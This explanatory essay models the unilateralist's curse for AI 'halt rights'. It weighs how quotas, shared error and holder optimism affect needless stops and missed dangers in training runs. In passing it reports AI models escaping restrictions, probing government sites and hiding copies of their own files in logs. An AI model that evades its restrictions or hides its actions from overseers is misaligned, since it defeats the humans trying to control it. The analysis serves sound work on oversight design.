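# The unilateralist's curse and distributed rights to halt AI work

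## What is the unilateralist's curse, and how does it apply to rights to halt AI work?

The unilateralist's curse is a bias in group decisions. It arises when any member of a group can take a step on behalf of all, the members share the same goal, and each relies on their own estimate of whether the step would do good. The group then takes the step too often, because one member who overestimates its value can act alone. Oxford researchers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the bias. Most of their examples involve people who go ahead with something, such as publishing a secret or releasing a species, but the reasoning also applies to people who can stop something.

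Suppose ten people at an AI developer can each stop a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. A safety test gives an odd result, and all ten review it. Nine conclude that the run is safe to continue, but the tenth disagrees and stops it. The tenth person may have noticed something the others missed. But if the nine were right, the run was stopped needlessly, even though everyone acted carefully and in good faith and the group as a whole judged the run well. The same thing would have happened if any other member of the group had been the one alarmed. Giving another ten people the same power makes a needless stop more likely, even if they are no more nervous than the first ten.

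A *halt right* is the power to stop a piece of AI work, such as a training run, deployment or research project, at least temporarily. A *holder* is a person or body that has this right. The *quota* is the number of holders who must call for a stop before the work stops. The case above has a quota of one, which makes it a *one-person rule*. Each holder has a *threshold*, the estimate of the work's value below which that holder calls for a stop. The system can fail through a *mistaken stop*, which halts work that it would have been better to continue, or a *mistaken continuation*, which continues work that it would have been better to stop. "Better" means better for everyone the work affects, which may differ from what is better for the developer.

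### The definition and its conditions

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of agents who could each undertake some initiative. The initiative's true value depends on what it contributes to the common good, not on who undertakes it. No agent knows that value. Each estimates it independently, some too high and some too low, and acts if the estimate is positive. When the true value is negative, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates it enough to act.

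"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a hypothetical case in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by emitting sulfate aerosols. Nineteen consider it and decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, so the nation most in favor determines the climate for everyone.

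Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical case is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits there. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin did, with a dozen or two animals from England, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The case fits the definition loosely. Austin reportedly looked forward to "a spot of hunting", which is not obviously an estimate of the common good, and nothing in the story shows that other landowners had considered the idea and rejected it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge two further cases: a magazine's publication of the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat's decision to tell colleagues that a uranium chain reaction was possible. These cases illustrate how the curse could work, but the argument for believing in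 it rests on the logic.

That reasoning depends on conditions, two of which matter a good deal for halt rights. The first is that the holders make *independent errors*, meaning mistakes with no common cause. If all ten people rely on the same flawed safety test, they have a *shared error*, and to that extent ten holders are little different from one. The second is that the holders take their own estimates at face value. A holder who knows that nine others have the same power can allow for that before acting, and the curse describes what happens when holders don't. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, therefore disputes the common idea that the curse affects collective action by any kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues accept that holders can make this allowance, and under their own remedy, the "principle of conformity", people in such positions should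 be less ready to act alone.

### Halting as the initiative

In the case of AI work, the initiative is the halt. Suppose the training run is really worth +2, on a scale where zero means that continuing and stopping are equally good. The ten holders estimate its worth at 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and −4. Their average is 2, which is correct. Each would stop the run only if their own estimate were below zero. Nine of the ten would continue, but if any one holder can halt the run, the holder who estimated −4 stops it.

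The same ten people can also be described by how they value halting, which reverses the sign of every number. The halt's true value is −2, nine people give it a negative value, and one puts it at +4. This has the same structure as the geoengineering case, with a halt in place of the aerosols. The outcome depends on the most extreme member of the group, who has the lowest estimate of the work and therefore the highest estimate of the halt. With a quota of two, the outcome would have depended on the second-lowest estimate of the work, which is 1, and the run would have continued.

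The example also shows why the bias is easy to overlook. People tend to trust groups, and the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 supports this by showing that a group of reasonably competent people with independent errors becomes more reliable as it grows. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse, in a sense, the obverse of that result. As the group grows, the average of its estimates settles towards the truth, while the most extreme estimate moves away from it. Ten people who would decide well as a jury can therefore raise too many false alarms if each can act alone.

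In the original paper, Bostrom and colleagues explicitly extend the term to cases in which any member of a group can "spoil" an initiative, typically because it needs everyone's cooperation. Their first illustration comes from Norse myth. The goddess Hel promises to release the dead god Baldr if all things, living and dead, weep for him. Everything weeps except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld. More ordinary cases include a rehearsal that needs the full cast and a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it. They judge these cases "formally equivalent" to the original curse with the sign reversed. A one-person rule over a training run has the same structure as the treaty, since the run continues only as long as everyone with the right to halt it lets it continue.

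The equivalence concerns how often a group errs in one direction, not how much harm each error does. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is worse when nobody can undo the initiative and milder when somebody can, though even then people waste effort on reversing mistakes and may end up in a tug-of-war. A developer can usually restart a halted run, whereas nobody can unpublish the design of a bomb, so the curse should often be milder for rights to halt. Letting any one holder halt the work also protects against mistaken continuation, which then happens only if *every* holder overrates the work. That protection is the reason for giving the right to many people.

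### The kinship with the winner's curse

Bostrom and colleagues modelled the term "unilateralist's curse" on the "winner's curse", an older term from the study of auctions. Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, trace the older idea to three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who claimed in 1971 that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on early offshore drilling leases. The oil under a tract is worth about the same to whichever company wins it, but each company has only its own estimate of that value. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win. So even if the estimates are right on average, the winner's is probably too high, and a company that ignores this will overpay.

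Economists were sceptical at first, because the claim implied that experienced firms kept repeating an expensive error, and the field data allowed other explanations. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, tested it by having 419 business students bid in sealed auctions for items such as a quantity of coins. Each item was worth $8.00, which the students didn't know. They underestimated the value, at $5.13 on average, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. Results varied widely, and the expected winning bid was below $8.00 in 22 of the 48 auctions, so the winner's curse is a tendency, not a certainty. Similarly, a staff that is on average too relaxed about its own work could still produce needless stops if its most worried member can halt the work alone.

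The students also didn't adjust their bids to the number of rivals. Groups ranged from 4 to 26 people, and Bazerman and Samuelson found that group size had no significant effect on bids, although a bidder facing 25 rivals has much more reason for caution than one facing three. Experience gives only limited protection. Kagel and Levin report that people who had learned to avoid the winner's curse with four bidders succumbed to it again with seven, and that industry executives in the laboratory did no better than students.

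Halt rights have the same structure as these auctions, except that the lowest estimate of the work's value decides the outcome instead of the highest bid. The motives differ, since a bidder wants a bargain for herself and the holder of a halt right, in the pure case, wants what is best for everyone. A bidder who overpays can also learn from the loss, whereas someone who halts a training run may never learn whether it was safe. The experiments therefore give some reason to doubt that holders will adjust, unprompted, for how many of them there are, but they don't measure how often real holders would stop real work.

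### Honest disagreement and conflicting aims

The unilateralist's curse can produce a bad decision without any flaw in the character of whoever made it. In the model, all the agents act for the common good, and their individual errors are not biased in either direction. A manager who halts a rival team's project to get its computers is abusing a halt right, and better-informed estimates will not prevent that. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) distinguish such cases in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working-paper version, noting that a self-interested agent can harm the common good simply because its own interests diverge from it.

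They also treat bias in the individual estimates as a separate matter. If everyone is too optimistic about an initiative, the group will go wrong more often, but a single optimist acting alone would also go wrong. They allow that a pessimistic bias might offset the curse, although they suspect this is rare. By the same reasoning, a rule that lets any one person halt work could usefully correct for a workforce that is too optimistic about its own AI models. Whether AI developers have such a workforce is an empirical question that can't be settled with the theoretical model of the curse.

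Real disputes mix conflicts of aims with honest disagreements among people who share an aim. One of the 2016 paper's examples of spoiling is the United Nations Security Council, where each of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues grant that some vetoes reflect national interest, while others may reflect honest differences about the common good. Reports from inside AI companies show a similar mixture. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) describes insiders who agree that nobody yet has a technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Some of them think the problem is fixable, and others think the companies should stop training new models entirely. People who share an aim could disagree in this way, and the curse would apply if each of them held a halt right. Mills also reports employees' fears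 that executives will choose profit over safety. A halt right might serve as a check on that conflict of aims, but the curse does not cover it.

### Decisions in hours or days

The obvious remedy for the curse is for the people involved to talk to one another. If the ten people in the example had compared notes, the tenth might have persuaded the other nine or been persuaded by them. Bostrom and colleagues begin their discussion of remedies with communication, but they note that it takes time and money, that participants may not be able to identify one another, and that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing.

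When there is time, institutions can do much to counter the curse. American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, and they had until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 to argue about the conditions for resuming it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that long and tedious negotiation, of the kind that produces pollution treaties, already defuses the curse in many areas by making the parties share their estimates. He expects the curse to matter most where society has no such protection, and he names future AI as an example.

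Some AI decisions leave time for discussion. Anthropic, for example, did not have to decide within the hour when it put off pretraining its next model until at least January, a delay that Lotz (2026) reported at the end of November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Other decisions are much more urgent. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged a breach in one OpenAI training run within 15 minutes, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Someone with the right to halt a run in that situation can't consult all the other holders first, so she acts on a hasty private estimate, which is likely to contain a larger error than a considered one. This makes needless stops more likely, but waiting is also more dangerous, since a model that has got around its restrictions can do harm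 while people confer.

Such decisions also recur. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, counted two pauses in less than three months. OpenAI announced both as its own decisions, so neither is an example of a one-person rule. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. A developer that faces the choice once in ten years can absorb one needless stop, but with many holders and a quota of one, needless stops would add up if it faced the choice several times a year.

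## How often does work stop when any one person can stop it?

Each additional person who can halt the work raises the chance of a needless stop. The size of the increase depends on how close the decision is and how much these people's mistakes have in common. A short probability model shows both effects, using the set-up from Bostrom and colleagues with the halt as the initiative.

### The model

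Let V be the true value of continuing the work, so that continuing is right if V is positive and stopping is right if V is negative. The N holders of the right to stop the work don't know V, but each has an estimate equal to V plus an error. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero, so overestimates and underestimates are equally common and large errors are rarer than small ones. The standard deviation of the errors, σ (sigma), measures their typical size, with about two thirds of estimates falling within one σ of V. Any one holder can stop the work, and each does so if their estimate is below zero.

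Start with one holder and a piece of work that deserves to continue. She lets it continue unless she underestimates it by more than V. The chance that she lets it continue is Φ(V/σ), where Φ (phi) gives the share of a bell curve lying below a certain point, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%. If the holders' errors are independent, the chance that all N let the work continue is that figure multiplied by itself N times. The chance that somebody stops it is whatever remains:

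1 − Φ(V/σ)^N

Suppose V = +σ, so the work is worth continuing by a margin equal to the typical error. A single holder stops it 16% of the time. The chance of a stop is 58% with five holders, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty. Each holder is still wrong only 16% of the time, but the work continues only if all of them are right.

The group's information is much better than these figures suggest. If the ten holders averaged their estimates and stopped only when the average was below zero, they would stop this work about once in 1,300 cases. Under a one-person rule, the outcome depends on the lowest of the ten estimates, which is on average about 1.5σ below the true value.

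Now suppose V = −σ, so the work should stop. Each holder has a 16% chance of overrating the work enough not to stop it. With five holders, all of them make this mistake in about one in 10,000 cases.

| Holders | Stop good work (V = +σ) | Stop very good work (V = +2σ) | Miss bad work (V = −σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1 in 100 million |
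| 20 | 97% | 37% | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

For a given number of holders, the chance that someone stops the work depends only on the ratio of its value, V, to the holders' typical error, σ. The curse is therefore mainly a problem when V is small relative to σ. Ten holders stop work worth 3σ only about 1% of the time. Poor evidence can make the curse worse by raising σ. If holders have minutes instead of days to decide and their typical error doubles, work that was worth 2σ is now worth 1σ, and the chance that at least one of ten holders stops it rises from 21% to 82%.

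### How far apart estimates of AI risk lie

Nobody has measured σ for a decision about a real training run. The nearest evidence comes from surveys that ask people how dangerous AI is overall, and the answers vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analyzed 1,321 AI researchers' answers to a 2023 survey question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

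So the most alarmed twentieth of the researchers were at least 65 percentage points above the median, while nobody could be more than 5 points below it. In a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (23 points), the top twentieth would start at about 54% instead of 70%. On this question, the alarmed side has a longer tail than the normal distribution in the model, and the outcome of a one-person rule depends on that side.

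The survey figures also allow a calculation that doesn't assume a bell curve. Suppose a holder would stop frontier AI work if they believed the risk was 70% or more. About one researcher in twenty gave an answer that high. If a developer chose ten holders at random from these researchers, the chance that at least one would stop the work would be about 40%. With twenty holders, it would be about 64%. The median risk estimate in both groups would still be near 5%.

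People who work or have worked at the leading developers also differ widely in their estimates of the risk from AI. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of their public estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Some of the gap between these numbers comes from their different time limits and conditions rather than from disagreement.

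Some of it is also guesswork. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts his own figure at 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". If he is right, σ is large, and even careful holders' estimates will often be far from the truth.

Forecasting panels measure expert disagreement more rigorously, though mostly on other questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), 339 experts forecast AI's capabilities and effects. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. On one question, a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another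 quarter expected less than 10%. The experts had thought about their answers, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

In May and June 2026, the same panel forecast the risk of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert's probability is 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These medians don't show how high the most alarmed experts' estimates are, but they do show one source of disagreement. Two holders who disagree only about the pace of progress could give probabilities that differ by a factor of five, and their estimates should move closer together as they see how fast the models improve.

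None of these spreads can be used directly as σ, because a holder deciding whether to halt one training run has to weigh what that run adds to the danger against what the world would lose without it. Someone who puts the overall risk at 70% might still let a small, well-guarded experiment continue. But the surveys make it hard to believe that a large group of holders would cluster around one view, and they suggest that the holder furthest from the middle will often be very far from it.

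### When holders make the same mistake

Colleagues at one developer will share some of their errors. We can model this by splitting each error into a part common to all the holders and a part private to each, both with variance σ²/2, half the total. Each holder is as accurate as before and still stops good work 16% of the time when V = +σ.

Ten such holders stop the good work about 54% of the time, down from 82%, because their objections now tend to come together. When the error they share makes the work look better than it is, hardly anyone objects, and when it makes the work look worse, several people object at once. One objection is enough to stop the work, so the extra objections have no effect and the work stops less often.

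Shared error weakens the protection against bad work far more. When V = −σ, ten holders with fully independent errors all miss the danger about once in 100 million cases. If half the error variance is shared, they miss it about once in 200. If all of it is shared, they stop good work 16% of the time and miss bad work 16% of the time, as one holder would. The tiny probabilities in the table above assume fully independent errors, so they should not reassure anyone about a real developer.

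AI systems are an extreme example of close agreement. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones.

This agreement is weak evidence that 10% is correct. Kauk argues that the answers are not independent judgments and probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk allows that newer models may agree because they know more about their own abilities, but shared data or similar training would also produce the pattern. If a developer gave ten AI monitors the power to halt a run, it would probably see fewer needless stops than with ten people who disagreed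 as widely as the researchers. It would also have much less protection than ten independent monitors would provide.

### When all the holders are too optimistic

A shared error may favor the work in one case and count against it in another, but a workforce may also lean the same way every time. Suppose every holder overrates the work by σ on average, with independent errors around that amount. Good work worth +σ then looks like +2σ to the typical holder, and at least one of ten holders stops it about 21% of the time. Bad work worth −σ looks like zero, so each holder has a 50% chance of missing the danger, and all ten miss it about once in 1,000 cases.

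A one-person rule largely corrects for this optimism. A single holder with the same optimism would miss the bad work half the time. Ten such holders almost never miss it, and they stop good work only slightly more often than one unbiased holder would. But this result again depends on the holders' errors being independent. If the ten holders are too optimistic by σ and share half their error variance, they miss the bad work one time in eleven.

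| Ten holders | Stop good work (V = +σ) | Miss bad work (V = −σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, independent errors | 82% | 1 in 100 million |
| Unbiased, half the variance in common | 54% | 1 in 200 |
| Optimistic by σ, independent errors | 21% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Optimistic by σ, half the variance in common | 13% | 1 in 11 |

The last row probably describes a real company better than the first, although nobody has measured the optimism or the overlap. Ten holders like those in the last row do only somewhat better than one unbiased person, who would get each case wrong 16% of the time.

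### Are staff at AI developers too optimistic?

In the model, optimism means rating a particular piece of work as more valuable, or safer, than it really is. A researcher can put the risk of human extinction at 10% and still be too optimistic about next month's training run, for instance because she overestimates how much good a careful company does by staying ahead of careless ones.

There are two main reasons to expect such optimism. The first is selection, since people who think the work is too dangerous are less likely to take a job doing it and more likely to leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 to warn about the danger. Others had already left AI companies with similar warnings (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

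Resignations of this kind matter more under a one-person rule than their effect on the average estimate suggests. If the holder who estimated −4 in the earlier example had resigned a month before, the average would have risen only from 2 to about 2.7, but nobody would have stopped the run.

Selection can also favour stopping, since some people join AI companies because they are worried about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on the subject, the median audience member put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, and partly to changes in the question and answer format and the gap of more than two years between the surveys. A developer that gave halt rights only to its safety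 team might well be giving them to people who lean towards stopping.

The second reason is money. Axios describes pressure on the leading companies from shareholders, investors and bosses to build quickly, which plans to sell shares to the public could increase. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Such pressure could make people believe the work is safer than it is, or it could make them less willing to act on their beliefs without changing those beliefs. In the model, a holder with accurate beliefs who waits until her estimate falls below −σ behaves exactly like one who is too optimistic by σ and stops at zero, so an outsider who saw only how often people halted work couldn't tell the two apart.

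Recent public statements suggest that at least some of the workforce is worried. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon's warning while remaining at the company. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that works on overseeing AI systems, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he is right, the group's inclination to halt work would depend on whether the developer gave the rights to its senior staff or to everyone.

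Researchers in general also seem uneasy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between industry experts' forecasts and those of other experts, few of them statistically significant. But those forecasts were about AI's progress and effects, and someone who predicts progress accurately can still misjudge whether a given model is safe.

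The people who resign, sign statements or post warnings have chosen to speak, so their views may not be typical of their colleagues. VandeHei and Allen also mention critics who think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract favorable regulation. Even sincere warnings are about AI in general rather than particular runs. A developer could test whether its staff are too optimistic about particular runs by asking them to record forecasts, such as the chance that a model gets around its restrictions, and comparing the forecasts with what happens. Until somebody does this, shared optimism among AI developers is a reasonable suspicion, with some evidence on each side.

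### Repeated chances to stop

So far, each holder has had only one decision to make. During a long training run she has many, because every new test result is a reason to reconsider whether to halt. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when doctors check the results of a clinical trial as they come in and stop as soon as a difference between treatments looks statistically significant. With the usual 5% standard, a single check on a treatment that has no effect produces a false positive 5% of the time.

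Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), calculated how the chance of a false positive rises when researchers test their data repeatedly as it accumulates. A few tests are enough to raise it noticeably, from 5% with one test to about 14% with five. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a blog post, repeated their calculations for trials with yes-or-no outcomes by simulating each case 10,000 times, and nearly all the results matched to the first significant figure.

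Five independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 23% of the time. The rate for five looks is lower because each look includes the data from the earlier ones, so the errors overlap. Shared error among holders has the same effect, but here the overlap is between one person's judgments at different times.

Repeated looks at good work should raise the chance of a halt less than the trial result suggests. That result describes a treatment with no effect, where more data never pulls the result clearly away from zero. Good work has a positive value, and a sensible holder's estimate should settle near that value as evidence accumulates. Suppose again that V = +σ, and that a holder looks five times, with each look adding as much new evidence as the first. If she averages everything she has seen, the chance that she ever stops the work rises only from 16% to about 20%. With ten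 such holders whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one stops it rises from 82% to about 89%.

A holder who judges only by the latest result is much more likely to stop good work than one who also weighs the earlier results. Her five looks are five separate chances to be wrong, so she stops the work 58% of the time, as often as five holders who look once each. Ten holders who behave like this will almost certainly stop it. Frequent reviews therefore do fairly little harm if holders carry their evidence forward from one review to the next, but a great deal if they start over with every odd test result.

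Carrying evidence forward helps less when the decisions concern different models with different tests, since what a holder learned about one run may be of little use in judging the next. Suppose a developer with ten holders faces four such decisions a year, and in each, continuing is better than stopping by 2σ. Each decision then has a 21% chance of a mistaken stop, so the chance of at least one in the year is about 60%.

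## When should one person's alarm be enough?

For a given group of holders, a higher quota makes the group less likely to stop work by mistake and more likely to continue it by mistake. Choosing a quota therefore means deciding how much of one mistake to accept to avoid the other.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies this trade-off in organizations whose reviewers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. It compares two extreme ways of combining the reviewers' judgments. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a *polyarchy*, one reviewer's approval is enough. A developer that lets any one of several people halt work is a hierarchy in this sense, however informal the company, because the work goes ahead only if everyone who holds that right accepts it.

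The approval rule affects which mistakes reviewers tend to make, even when their judgment stays the same. Suppose two reviewers each judge correctly 84% of the time and make independent errors. In a hierarchy, where both must approve a project, they reject 29% of good projects and accept fewer than 3% of bad ones. In a polyarchy, where either can approve a project alone, they reject fewer than 3% of good projects and accept 29% of bad ones.

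Real organizations show the same pattern. In *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, Csaszar (2012) examined more than 150,000 stock purchases by 609 mutual funds. Funds where any one manager could buy a stock bought 26 stocks a quarter on average, while funds where the managers had to agree bought 16. The funds that let one manager decide missed fewer stocks that went on to do well, but bought more that did badly. Csaszar controlled for size, risk and investment style, but the funds chose their own structures, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

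Neither extreme, requiring one approval or requiring everyone's, is best in general. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares every quota in between and finds that a group should require more approvals when the projects it considers are worse. For halt rights, requiring more approvals to continue means that fewer votes are needed to stop.

### Deriving the best quota

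Suppose each holder of the right to halt reviews a piece of work and votes to stop it or let it continue. Stopping is better if the work is dangerous, and continuing is better if it is safe. Every holder has the same probability, p, of being right in either case, and the holders' errors are independent.

A holder votes to stop dangerous work with probability p and safe work with probability 1 − p, so a stop vote is p/(1 − p) times as likely if the work is dangerous as if it is safe. With p = 0.84, that ratio is 0.84/0.16 = 5.25. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, each stop vote multiplies the odds of danger by 5.25 and each go vote divides them by 5.25. A stop vote and a go vote therefore cancel out, and only the difference between the number of stop votes and the number of go votes matters.

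The decision also depends on the *cost ratio*, which is the cost of a mistaken continuation divided by the cost of a mistaken stop. If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, stopping is worthwhile whenever the odds of danger are better than 1 to 100. More generally, the group should stop when the odds of danger multiplied by the cost ratio exceed 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group should stop if:

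ln(prior odds of danger) + ln(cost ratio) + (stop votes − go votes) × ln(p/(1 − p)) > 0

The first term reflects how likely danger seemed before anyone voted, and is negative if danger seemed less likely than not. The second term is positive if missing a danger is worse than stopping needlessly. The third term adds the votes, each weighted by ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for a holder who is only guessing (p = 0.5) and rises as holders become more reliable.

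Nitzan and Paroush (1984) proved in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* that no other way of combining such votes does better on average. Their theorem builds on *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), which dealt with people who share a goal but may differ in ability. *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997) generalized these results.

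### An example with ten holders

Suppose ten holders each have p = 0.84, close to the accuracy of the typical holder in the earlier bell-curve model. If 5% of the work they review is dangerous, the prior odds of danger are 1 to 19, so the first term is −2.94. With a cost ratio of 100, the second term is +4.61. Their sum is +1.66, almost exactly the weight of one vote.

Before anyone votes, the group should lean towards stopping, because a 5% chance of losing 100 by continuing is worse than a 95% chance of losing 1 by stopping. The work should continue only if the votes to continue outnumber the votes to stop by more than one. With ten holders, the work should stop on a five–five tie and continue on a six–four vote in favour, so the best quota is five votes to stop.

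The last column of the table gives this group's average loss per decision under each quota, counting a mistaken stop as 1 and a mistaken continuation as 100.

| Votes needed to stop | Stop safe work | Miss dangerous work | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 1 in 90 million | 0.78 |
| 2 | 49.2% | 1 in 1.7 million | 0.47 |
| 3 | 20.6% | 1 in 70,000 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 6.1% | 1 in 4,900 | 0.06 |
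| 5 | 1.3% | 1 in 510 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1 in 77 | 0.07 |

Under the one-person rule, this group's losses are about 35 times as large as under a quota of five, and nearly all of them come from needless stops. Requiring a sixth vote would prevent most of the remaining needless stops, but the harm from missing more dangers would outweigh that benefit.

The best quota falls slowly as the cost ratio rises. Five votes are best at ratios from 19 to about 520, four up to about 14,000, three up to about 400,000 and two up to about 11 million. Only above that should one alarm stop the work against nine votes to continue. Estimates of the real cost ratio vary widely, and 100 is only an illustration.

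One alarm is enough at much lower stakes when the group is small. The one-person rule becomes best at a cost ratio of 19 with two holders, about 100 with three and about 2,700 with five. Each extra holder multiplies this ratio by 5.25, because a lone objector has one more approval to outweigh. Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 paper gives a related rule of thumb for people who are equally prone to both kinds of error: the best quota rises by about one for every two people added to the group. A developer that sensibly let any one of three people halt work should therefore reconsider the quota if it extends the right to twenty.

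The one-person rule also stops being best when the stakes are high enough. With three holders, once the cost ratio passes about 2,700, even three approvals provide too little reassurance, and the work should stop whatever the vote. Nitzan and Paroush covered this case in a corollary, which says that a decision maker should not consult anyone if the starting position outweighs all the votes combined. In this model, the one-person rule is best only in a middle range, where only unanimous approval provides enough reassurance to continue.

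### Approvals that share an error

The figure of 11 million is so high because, in the model, nine independent approvals are overwhelming evidence of safety. Few people would put that much trust in nine colleagues who had all read the same test report, since their judgments would not be fully independent.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of shared error, that half of the variance in each holder's error is common to all ten. The best quota at a cost ratio of 100 then falls from five to three. The one-person rule becomes best at a cost ratio of about 390 instead of 11 million.

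Shared error weakens the protection that a one-person rule provides, but it weakens the protection of higher quotas too. If a misleading test has reassured most of the group, five people are unlikely to object, and the one objector may be the only person whose private judgment was strong enough to overcome the test. The nine approvals largely rest on that same test, so they count for much less against her objection than nine independent approvals would.

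### Danger that is hard to see

The formula also assumes that each holder recognizes danger as reliably as safety. Holders might instead miss most dangers but rarely raise false alarms. Suppose that each of ten holders votes to stop dangerous work 30% of the time and safe work 1% of the time, and that their errors are still independent. A stop vote is then 30 times as likely if the work is dangerous, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 30. A go vote reduces those odds by only 29%, because these holders usually vote go whether the work is dangerous or safe.

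If each holder raises false alarms 1% of the time, one stop vote and nine go votes leave the odds of danger slightly higher than before the vote. With a 5% prior chance of danger, the one-person rule becomes best once missing dangerous work is about 14 times as bad as stopping safe work. The rule stops safe work about 10% of the time and misses dangerous work about 3% of the time. If holders raised false alarms 10% of the time, the rule would become best at a ratio of about 60, and the group would then stop nearly two thirds of safe work.

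Sah and Stiglitz showed in 1988 that a group should require more than a majority to approve a project if reviewers are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one, and if accepting a random project without review would lose money on average. The case for a low quota for halting work is therefore strongest where a danger leaves few visible traces. It is weaker where many ordinary events look alarming, because a lone alarm is more likely to be false.

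### Evidence that only one person has

An alarm can also deserve more weight than other votes because of what the person raising it has seen. The strength of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the work is dangerous than if it is safe.

Suppose one holder opens a log and finds that the model has been hiding copies of its own files. Logs like this turn up in 40% of dangerous runs and 0.2% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 200. The other nine holders have seen only a summary page that would look the same whether or not the run was dangerous, so their approvals don't change the odds. The log raises the odds of danger from 1 to 19 to 200 to 19, a probability of about 91%. The work should stop even if stopping by mistake would do as much harm as continuing by mistake.

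If we counted the same ten judgments as equally informed votes, with p = 0.84, we would estimate the odds of danger at about 1 in 11 million. A quota of five would let the run continue.

Silence is easy to mistake for approval when people hold halt rights. Nitzan and Paroush assumed that nobody abstains, but holders of halt rights usually leave a record only when they object. The record therefore looks the same whether nine silent holders checked the work carefully or were busy with something else. To weigh an objection against the other holders' views, a developer needs to know who checked the work and what they checked.

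The weight of the alarm depends just as much on how often safe work produces the same evidence. If hidden copies turned up in 10% of safe runs, perhaps because of a harmless backup process, the likelihood ratio would be 4 and the probability of danger about 17%. That would still justify a stop at a cost ratio of 100, but not at a ratio of 3. The person who finds the log may not know how common such logs are. Under a one-person rule, her alarm stops the work whether or not it is well founded, while a higher quota requires her to persuade others, which takes time. One way to combine the two rules is to let one person stop work briefly and require more people to keep it stopped.

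### Holders who differ in skill or confidence

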